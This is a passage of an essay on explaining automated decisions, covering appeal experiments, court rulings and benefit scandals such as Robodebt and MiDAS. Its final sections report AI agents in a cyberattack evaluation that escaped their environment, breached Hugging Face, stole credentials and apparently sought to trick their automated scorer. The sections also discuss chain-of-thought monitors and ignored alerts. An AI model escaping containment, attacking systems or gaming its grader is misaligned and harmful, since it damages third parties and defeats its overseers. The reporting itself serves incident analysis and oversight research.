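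A better test would include real errors, so that some participants had good reason to appeal. Researchers could have participants fill in a form about themselves, deliberately corrupt some of the entries, and then let software use the forms to decide who gets a bonus. Some of those refused would get no explanation, some an empty one, some a false one, and some an accurate list of the entries the software had used. The researchers would then count appeals separately for people with correct entries and people with corrupted ones. If an empty explanation reduced appeals in both groups, it would be reassuring even people who had good reason to appeal.

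### The case for limited transparency

Some of these findings also support a case for showing the public less. On this view, officials should publicly justify their decisions, giving the grounds and saying who is answerable, but need not publish their deliberations, the code or the training data. If the official answered the woman's question by showing her several hundred decision trees on a screen, the woman would know no more than before, despite the amount disclosed. A bank could instead tell an applicant that a loan of this size needs a certain amount of collateral, because many borrowers with less have defaulted, and that a named clerk will hear his appeal.

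People who set the aims of a system need to ask basic questions and change their minds, and both are harder in front of an audience. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued for similar reasons that all organisations need some privacy in which to reason. Disclosure can also backfire, because real decision-making is usually messier than people expect, and those who cannot read published code may suspect that the agency runs a different version. A justification, by contrast, is short enough for people to use, and officials who know they will have to give one have a reason to think harder before they decide.

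The obvious danger is that officials could decide for bad reasons and publish good ones, and nobody without access to the process could find out. One reply is that people behave less differently in private than the public imagines. The political scientist Daniel Naurin found in 2007 that even lobbyists in the European Union had to present serious arguments for their positions when speaking in private.

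This reply seems too optimistic when applied to AI. A lobbyist speaks to officials who may know the subject and will probably hear from the other side, whereas a claimant has one letter and nothing to compare it with. A post-hoc explanation can also be false without anyone intending it, as the tests of saliency maps and written reasoning showed. And if people trust an organisation more for giving any explanation at all, the organisation will not lose public trust by giving a bad one.

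Defenders of limited transparency accept that auditors and researchers should have access, which makes their case more convincing. These auditors and researchers would check the justification against the system, and the public would read the short version. This arrangement is close to Pasquale's qualified transparency and is reasonable for the public at large. However, it concerns only perceived legitimacy, not whether the system is just.

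A justification that only states the rule offers too little to the person refused. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) favour justifications because people should be able to challenge their outcomes, and they think descriptions of a system's inner workings do not serve this purpose well. To serve it, a justification would have to contain something the person could dispute, such as whose wages the agency had counted. The agency can supply this without publishing its code.

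### People with something to lose

Nearly everyone in these experiments read about a loss without suffering it. Researchers have good reasons for this, since it would be wrong to refuse people benefits at random, and people who have really lost may be angry about more than the procedure. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) came a little closer to a real loss by telling participants at random that an algorithm had passed or failed them. It also varied whether the algorithm's error rates differed between demographic groups. People tend to rate a process as fairer when it favours them, and Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional person, Kim, partly to reduce that effect. But their participants were therefore judging someone else's refusal, and may have judged it more calmly than a person who needed the money for rent.

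People who imagine losing in court also lack the private knowledge that makes an appeal worth bringing, because they have no real contract or witness to compare with the ruling. A real claimant knows which wages she is owed, and an explanation that mentions them might make her more likely to appeal. The Dublin study could therefore overestimate how much explanations discourage justified appeals.

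Stated intentions may mislead in the other direction too. Saying on a questionnaire that one would appeal takes little effort, but a real appeal takes time, may need a lawyer, and has an uncertain outcome. Many people who say they would appeal will never do so. If a real claimant needs strong motivation to appeal, a little reassurance from the agency may be enough to stop her.

Only evidence from real cases could show which of these effects is larger, and there is very little of it. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers have evaluated AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose own cases went through them. Evaluations measured efficiency and task performance much more often than whether people understood what had happened to them or had reason to think the procedure legitimate.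 A court could start to study this by giving different explanations to different groups of litigants, tracking their real appeals, and having an independent judge review a sample of the cases in which nobody appealed. Those cases matter most because a litigant whom the court has wrongly reassured will not appeal.

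## What courts have required

People who go to court over an automated decision usually have something real at stake, unlike most participants in experiments, and they have to tell a judge what they would need to know to challenge it. Since 2016, American and European courts have considered this question in cases about a prison sentence, teachers' jobs, fraud investigations, credit and help with energy bills. The courts applied different laws, and a court may order less disclosure than a person needs because the law allows no more. But the judges' reasons show which information would and would not have helped people.

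### A prison sentence and a teacher's job

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five years of supervision.

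Loomis objected that he could not find out how COMPAS had calculated his scores, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. American courts had already held that defendants must normally be able to see the report a judge relies on, since they are best placed to correct it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court thought those earlier cases were an imperfect comparison, because Loomis had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, including one stating that police had arrested him 12 times. He could therefore correct any wrong answer and argue from other evidence that the scores were too high.

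This would help a man whose record showed too many arrests, but not one whose scores gave too much weight to correct answers. An expert for Loomis testified that judges did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used his gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that considering gender made the scores more accurate, but it did not establish how COMPAS did so. It had also refused a brief from Northpointe, over Justice Shirley Abrahamson's objection.

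The court required warnings instead of disclosure. Any report that gives a judge COMPAS scores must include warnings that the method is secret, that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. It must also state that nobody has yet validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They also may not treat the scores as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Loomis lost largely because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

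These warnings are a weak substitute for being able to check the score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants still does not know how much to discount a particular defendant's score. Loomis's report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender went to prison, but the trial judge still mentioned them when he ruled out probation.

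Teachers in Houston had more success with a similar complaint. From 2011 to 2015 their school district rated them partly with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the average for the state and divided the difference by its standard error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest category. The district made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

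SAS kept its code secret from the teachers and from the district, which did not check the scores itself. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained that this made it impossible to contest a score. Teachers facing dismissal are entitled to reasons detailed enough to let them show any error. A clerk could have entered the wrong test results, or the code could have had a bug, and a teacher could not have discovered either mistake. She could not check her score from her own pupils' results, because it also depended on the results of pupils across the state. The district admitted that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score.

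Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed for using drugs. They knew the laboratory's general methods and had cross-examined its director, but the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court held that they were entitled to have the samples tested independently. Similarly, a general description of EVAAS did not allow a teacher to test her own score.

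The ruling was not final. The district had asked for judgment without a trial, and Smith let only the claim about fair procedure go forward. He rejected the teachers' other claims. One was that EVAAS measured teaching too poorly to be lawful, which he rejected because the constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The district settled in October 2017, agreeing to stop using EVAAS and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

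Loomis and the Houston teachers got different results partly because more depended on the teachers' scores. The Wisconsin court accepted that COMPAS had hardly influenced Loomis's sentence. Smith did not believe that a hearing officer in Houston could freely disregard a score that the district used to identify ineffective teachers. It seems right that people should be able to check a score more fully when more depends on it. But a court learns how much a score mattered mainly from the person who used it, and that person may be wrong about her own reasoning.

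### Flagged without knowing it

Unlike the Houston teachers, who knew their scores, many people in the Netherlands did not know that the government had examined them with SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI linked records from different agencies, such as those on work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing, and flagged people for possible fraud investigations. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people might otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. Officials had no duty to tell people individually that SyRI had flagged them.

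In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government had disclosed too little about the model for them to verify how it worked, and they could not see how people would defend themselves against a report they did not know about. They were also concerned about bias, since the authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. The government did not appeal.

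Most of the claimants were civil-society organisations. They won without having to produce someone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been very hard while people did not know that it had flagged them. The Wisconsin court told Loomis that he could dispute his scores with other evidence, but that option would not have helped people who did not know they had been flagged.

### The European right to an explanation

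The Hague court left open whether a SyRI report was itself an automated decision. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights over such decisions. Article 22 prohibits organisations from making a decision about someone solely by automated means if it has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law, or made with her explicit consent. Even then, she must be able to have a person intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

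Companies had found a way to divide an automated decision so that neither part seemed to come under these rules. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. But the lender could not have explained the score, because lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

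The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (CJEU, 2023). The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applied, which the CJEU left the German court to decide. Like Smith in Houston, the judges considered what happened in practice and did not simply accept the company's description of the score as one factor among others.

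A second case concerned what the explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. An Austrian court ordered the agency to explain the rating properly, but the authorities in Vienna thought it had already done so. An expert appointed by the next court disagreed and said CK should get her data, the formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. He also wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was genuine.

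In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The court derived this right from its purpose, which is to let people make full use of their right to contest a decision. They can't do that without first understanding the reasons for the decision. This reasoning is very close to the disputed premise of the procedural-justice argument. The court also held that a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complex to explain.

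However, the court did not require everything on the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It might be enough to explain how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. The court treated the accuracy of the data as a separate matter, since another part of Article 15 already entitles people to see the data an organisation holds about them.

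The ruling is less helpful to someone who receives a false explanation. CK could tell something was wrong because a company refused her a cheap phone contract while the agency described her credit as very good. If the agency had invented a plausible explanation for a low score, she would have had no reason to doubt it. Such an explanation is unlawful because it does not describe what was "actually applied", but someone still has to find out that it is false.

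### A score of 555

A small example shows how much depends on the form of the explanation. Suppose a lender gives every applicant 530 points. It adds 1 point for each month at her current address, up to 60, and 50 points if its records show no missed payment. It lends to anyone with at least 600 points. One applicant has lived at her address for 25 months, and the lender's records wrongly show a missed payment. Her score is

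530 + 25 = 555.

She might reasonably think that she should wait and apply again, but even after five years she would have only 590 points. If the lender corrected her record today, she would have

530 + 25 + 50 = 605.

| What the lender gives her | What she learns | What she may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| The code | How to calculate any score, and that waiting can bring at most 590 | That her own record shows a missed payment |
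| The factors used, with her own entries | That the lender counted 25 months and a missed payment | How much each entry counts, and whether waiting would be enough |
| A counterfactual explanation | That she would have got the loan without the missed payment | That moving house could cost her the loan again |

For this applicant, the counterfactual is probably the most useful of the three. She knows she has never missed a payment, and she now knows that she would have got the loan without the mistake. The list of factors would also help her, but only because it includes her own entries. If the lender wrote only that it considers "length of residence and payment history", she might wait five years for nothing.

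A counterfactual is reliable only if everything else stays the same. If the applicant has the record corrected but moves house before she applies again, she will have 580 points and will need another 20 months. She could have worked this out from the code. The lender also chooses which counterfactual to give her. It could truthfully say that she would have succeeded with 45 more points, but not explain how she could get them.

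The code also shows that nobody with a recorded missed payment can score more than 590, so the lender will never lend to such a person, however long ago the payment was due. This affects people other than this applicant, and an individual letter would not make it clear. A journalist or regulator could find it in the code in a minute and ask whether the lender intended it.

None of these disclosures alone would let the applicant check that the lender had calculated her score correctly. She needs both the formula and her own entries, as the Viennese expert recommended. The CJEU's objection to formulas hardly applies here, because the court referred only to complex formulas and anyone can add three numbers. If the score depended on a hundred factors that affect one another, she would need expert help of the kind the teachers' union in Houston could pay for.

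### Code for the public

In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a voucher for energy costs. According to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard*, the judges held that any public algorithm affecting people's rights must be transparent, and that this transparency is a constitutional right inseparable from democratic accountability. Civio, a Spanish organisation that campaigns for open government, had fought for the code for seven years, so it isn't a neutral source.

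One court found that an algorithm alone explains nothing and the other ordered the government to publish one, but the rulings do not conflict because the claims were different. CK wanted to know why a company had refused her, and she could not have learned that from a page of code. Civio wanted outsiders to be able to check whether BOSCO treats applicants in general as the law requires. An explanation of one refusal would not have helped them do that, because a program can be wrong about one kind of household and right about all the others.

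BOSCO's code is a good candidate for publication because the law specifies who is entitled to the voucher. A programmer can therefore compare the code with the law, as with the welfare software that Citron studied. The code of a neural network would reveal much less. To check one, outsiders would also need its parameters, information about its training data and a chance to test it.

Access to code can help individuals as well as the public. The Houston teachers needed technical information to contest individual dismissals. Their expert had much better access to the code than any teacher, but he still could not reproduce the scores. Someone refused a voucher in Spain may likewise need both the published code and the figures that the government entered for her. Her lawyer could learn from the code that BOSCO handles certain pensions wrongly, for example, but not that an official had entered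 her pension twice.

### Trade secrets and security

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a credit score could easily qualify. But the fact that one applicant was refused a loan because of one missed payment is worth very little to a competitor. Trade secrecy is therefore a better argument against publishing a private company's code than against giving the applicant an explanation. However, a competitor who collected enough explanations might reconstruct a formula as simple as the one above.

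In Wisconsin, the burden of Northpointe's secrecy fell on Loomis, whereas Smith placed the burden of SAS's secrecy on the public body that had bought the product. The school district argued that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its methods. Smith agreed, but said the district could not use SAS's secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. He thought the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

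This seems fairer, because the district chose the product and could have insisted on access before signing the contract, while the teachers had no say. It may also make some products unusable. After the settlement, the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the standard the court had set. That is a loss if the product was good, but nobody outside SAS could check whether it had calculated the scores correctly.

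The CJEU held that a company claiming that an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides whether the information stays secret. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this.

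Under this arrangement, a company can no longer end the matter by claiming that its method is secret. But a judge who examines the formula without the applicant may miss an error that she or her expert would have noticed. EU law on lawsuits over stolen trade secrets offers a possible solution. Courts in those cases may restrict who sees the secret, but they must let at least one person from each side and the lawyers see it. A court could give an applicant's side the same access and forbid them to use the information outside the case.

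Governments also cite security as a reason for secrecy. They may fear that attackers will find a weakness in published code and break into the system. That danger is real for some systems, although a government can publish a program without publishing its passwords or the personal files it processes, and other readers may report a weakness before anyone exploits it. According to Civio, the Spanish judges held that neither national security nor intellectual property automatically justifies secrecy. An agency could still try to show that releasing a particular part of its code would be dangerous.

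The other fear, raised by the Dutch government about SyRI, is that people who know how a system works will game it. That is little reason to hide BOSCO's code, because the conditions for the voucher are already public. The Hague ruling concerned the SyRI legislation as it stood, so it does not rule out a law that keeps some indicators secret and lets an independent body inspect them.

### A person who has to listen

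An explanation does little for people if nobody has to consider their objections. In 2020 the French human rights league complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber's software had blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare, and for low customer ratings. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, which is responsible for Uber because the company has its European base in Amsterdam, fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all in these decisions.

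A driver accused of a needless detour may have been avoiding a closed road. The record of his route will not show this, so he needs a chance to explain it to someone. He also needs to know which journey the software flagged, since he may have driven hundreds that month. A general description of Uber's fraud detection would not identify the journey, and meanwhile he cannot earn anything through the app.

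Uber disputes much of this. According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million*, a Reuters report that gives the fine in dollars, the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also considered the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that Uber told Reuters its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) confirmed on 4 November that Uber had appealed, so the decision may not stand.

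Even if it does, it may do less for drivers than the size of the fine suggests. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The experiments with overseers suggest that such an employee would let many mistakes through. The SCHUFA judgment makes this evasion harder, because a score can count as a decision even when someone else formally makes the final decision. But that case involved two separate companies, and the CJEU did not decide whether the same reasoning applies to an employee who approves the output of her own company's software.

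Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people in an organisation base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for employment, credit and public benefits. A person can ask the organisation for an explanation if the decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree, and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it supplements the GDPR.

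Under the original timetable, Article 86 would have applied from 2 August 2026. Amendments moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems used in areas such as credit and benefits. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from most of those duties, so someone could argue that it applies already. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the chapter with the postponed duties, so people probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

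Once it applies, Article 86 could help the woman whose disability claim an official refused on the software's recommendation. How much she learned would depend on what counts as a main element of the decision. If the agency only had to say that her income was above the limit, she would have to ask separately for the data it holds about her. If it also had to give the facts behind that finding, she could see at once that it had counted her sister's wages.

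## Investigations of systems that failed

Courts rule on the claims people bring to them, but an official inquiry can also investigate why officials built a system, what they knew about its faults and why they kept using it. Inquiries therefore provide some of the best evidence on whether opacity causes harm in practice, and which kind of opacity does.

### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt, the Australian system that averaged people's income, began as a way to save money. According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the minister for social services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, and officials used it to look for benefits overpaid as far back as 2010–11. The trade publication Mortgage Business reports that the scheme ran until November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

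A small example shows how averaging creates a debt. Take the worker who earned 26,000 dollars between January and June and nothing afterwards. Suppose, more simply than in the real rules, that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight, that a claimant can earn 100 dollars without losing any of it, and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. If she earns y dollars in a fortnight, and y is more than 100, her benefit is

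500 − 0.5(y − 100),

or nothing once that falls below zero. She claimed only for the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing, so the agency correctly paid her 13 × 500 = 6,500 dollars. Averaging gives her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year, which would entitle her to only 50 dollars each time, or 650 dollars in total. The agency would therefore demand 5,850 dollars from someone who had reported her income honestly and owed nothing.

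Averaging gives the right answer for people whose income never changes, and it can also err in the claimant's favour. A man who claims all year and earns 600 dollars every other fortnight is entitled to an average of 375 dollars a fortnight, but his averaged income of 300 dollars would entitle him to 400. These errors do not cancel out errors against claimants, because an agency looking for overpayments will act only on the errors against them.

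Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that Robodebt continued even though numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging and several oversight agencies held inquiries. Each tribunal decision cancelled one person's debt, and the tribunal did not generally publish decisions at that level, so the government could keep losing individual cases without having to change the method.

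The government hid its method and, more importantly, its own lawyers' advice, given before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, found "dishonesty and collusion" to stop the lack of a legal basis from coming to light. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) points out that she also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. Pasquale's qualified transparency relies on bodies like these to examine systems on the public's behalf, so her criticism is a warning about that approach.

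The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024). In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further 475 million dollars. The payments could not repair all of the harm, as witnesses at the Royal Commission included mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

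### False accusations in Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency was also under financial pressure when it adopted MiDAS, software that matched records and treated discrepancies as fraud. The agency owed the federal government 3.8 billion dollars in 2010, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and that an initial state review found 93 per cent of the findings were wrong. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024), the state later admitted that nobody had checked the software's conclusions and that automatically imposing large fines had made matters worse.

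Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency failed to give proper notice, and many people therefore learned of the accusations too late to appeal. The state upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people challenged. People who appealed may have had better cases than those who did not, but the state's own review found almost the same error rate.

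This is strong evidence for part of the procedural-justice argument. People missed appeals they would probably have won because they did not know that a decision existed, which is the most basic form of opacity. A person who knew that the agency had accused her of hiding wages could have answered with her payslips, without needing to know how MiDAS worked.

In January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began, a judge approved a $20 million settlement for people who had lost wages or other assets after a certain date. The software had accused about 40,000 people, according to the AI Incident Database, but lawyers identified only about 8,100 who qualified. If all of them claimed, each would receive about $2,470 before legal fees.

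Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on their childcare allowance. Officials could treat a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's allowance, which for some families meant tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a statistical model helped select applications for checking, and one factor it used was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed the selected files could not see why the model had given them a high score. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

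Pressure from lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament made the matter public. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. As in Australia, officials had received an internal warning. A lawyer at the tax authority advised in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

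The Dutch case supports the control argument more than the other cases do, because officials who cannot see why a file was selected may look for guilt instead of checking for a mistake. But the model only helped choose whom to investigate. The ruinous repayment demands came from how the authority and the courts interpreted the law, and making the model fully transparent would not have prevented them.

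### A grant that had to stay within its budget

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand, about 23 US dollars, a month to people with almost no income. It reached 16 million people after its launch in May 2020 but only 5.6 million by 2022, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley. New regulations that year allowed only online applications and often treated the software's decision as final. The software checked government databases and applicants' bank accounts. Any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for someone else, and an outdated database could show people as employed after they had lost their jobs.

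Some of the people behind the fall of 10.4 million may no longer have qualified, so the figure does not measure wrongful refusals. Still, Daily Maverick's *High court declares SRD grant regulations unconstitutional* (2025) reports that more than 17 million people had applied by October 2024 and only 8.5 million were receiving the grant. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank that sued the government with the campaign group #PayTheGrants, submitted sworn statements from 79 applicants.

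Judge Leonard Twala of the North Gauteng High Court ruled for the applicants in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). He declared the automated bank and database checks unlawful and held that income means money a person receives regularly. He also found that the online-only application had an "ulterior purpose". According to the passages quoted in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), the authorities had kept within their budget by putting procedural barriers in front of people who qualified.

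The regulations were public, so anyone could read that applications had to be online. According to Twala's findings, the government had not admitted why it chose these rules, and publishing the code would not have revealed the reason. Pamuk's system-level justification would have come closer, because it would have required officials to state publicly what they had designed the system to achieve. Others could then have compared that statement with the budget.

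The two organisations also pointed out that the South African agency rejected 99 per cent of appeals, according to allAfrica (2026). In Michigan, people won 92 per cent of theirs. A low success rate can mean that the original decisions were accurate, but it can also mean that the appeals repeated the original mistakes. For example, an applicant whose cousin's money passed through her account will lose again if the reviewer relies on the same bank record. An agency can therefore use the success rate to test its software only if reviewers look at new evidence.

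The government appealed against Twala's ruling, and in South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to Bizcommunity's *Sassa’s R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*.

### Simple rules and ignored warnings

| System | What stayed hidden, and from whom | People and period | Who exposed the fault | What stopped it |
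|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | From the public, that the scheme had no legal basis | More than 400,000, 2015–2019 | Claimants, campaigners and tribunals | A Federal Court case |
| Childcare allowance, Netherlands | From parents, why officials suspected them | Tens of thousands, about 2005–2019 | Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament | Political pressure and a change in how the courts read the law |
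| MiDAS, Michigan | From claimants, that the agency had accused them | About 40,000 accused, 2013–2015 | Claimants, unions and the state auditor | The automatic findings ended in 2015, the year of the class action |
| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa | From applicants, that the barriers served to limit numbers | Possibly millions, since 2022 | Applicants and two organisations | Nothing final, because the government's appeal is undecided |

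These cases are evidence against the view that the main danger is the complexity of modern AI. Only the Dutch authority used a statistical model of risk, and even there the model was not the main cause of the harm. Robodebt divided people's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. Interpretability research would not have helped, because the Australian government needed someone willing to tell ministers that the scheme was illegal, and ministers willing to listen.

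Transparency about the method was not enough. Tribunal members understood income averaging and said it was wrong, but nobody with the power to end the scheme had to act on what they said. A rule requiring the agency to publish every tribunal defeat, and to suspend the method after a certain number, might have helped more than any explanation in a debt notice.

However, simple faults are easier to discover. Someone with a payslip and a calculator can show that averaging gave the wrong result. If a neural network had learned to flag people with irregular work, each of them might have thought it was a mistake in her own file. If ten simple systems and ten learned models failed equally badly, and people discovered and investigated eight of the first and two of the second, four-fifths of the inquiries would concern simple systems. The benefit scandals therefore show that simple software can do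 enormous harm, but they are poor evidence that learned models do less harm.

These faults would also have been harder to correct in a more complex system. A claimant who knew Robodebt's method could check her own debt, but she could not have checked it using a list of several million parameters.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI, which develops some of the most capable AI models in the world, also learned late what its systems had done. In July 2026, in what it thought was a closed environment, it was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The AI agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

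Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not identify whose it was. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July one of OpenAI's own alerts went off. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised at that point that both companies were investigating the same incident.

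Some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that on 27 June a security tool raised an alarm that responders traced to the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. When OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

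The information was in different places, and nobody whose job was to stop the tests had all of it. Burrell's three kinds of opacity do not describe this well, because nobody had to keep a secret from the security team, the team had ample expertise, and the agents wrote much of their reasoning in readable English.

OpenAI already had software that monitored chains of thought, but did not run it on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That gives some support to Korbak and colleagues' argument that readable reasoning can expose dangerous plans. But OpenAI had improved the monitors after the attack using what it had learned about these behaviours, an advantage no monitor would have had in early July. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff on call let the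 evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

### What the records could show

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacking agents' actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside computer. It inferred from these actions that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

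Investigators with better records reached a different conclusion. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

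The difference matters for preventing another attack. A company that thought the agents were after the answers might hide the answers better, which would not remove the motive METR found. Without the reasoning, investigators would have had to guess the agents' purpose from their actions, as Hugging Face did. Written reasoning can misrepresent why a model acted, but METR could compare it with messages and actions from hundreds of agents, which makes it much better evidence than one model's account of one answer.

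The amount of access also mattered. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI gave them another 1,196, with some overlap, and they significantly revised and expanded their report. If OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, the public's independent report would have rested on a selection made by the company under investigation.

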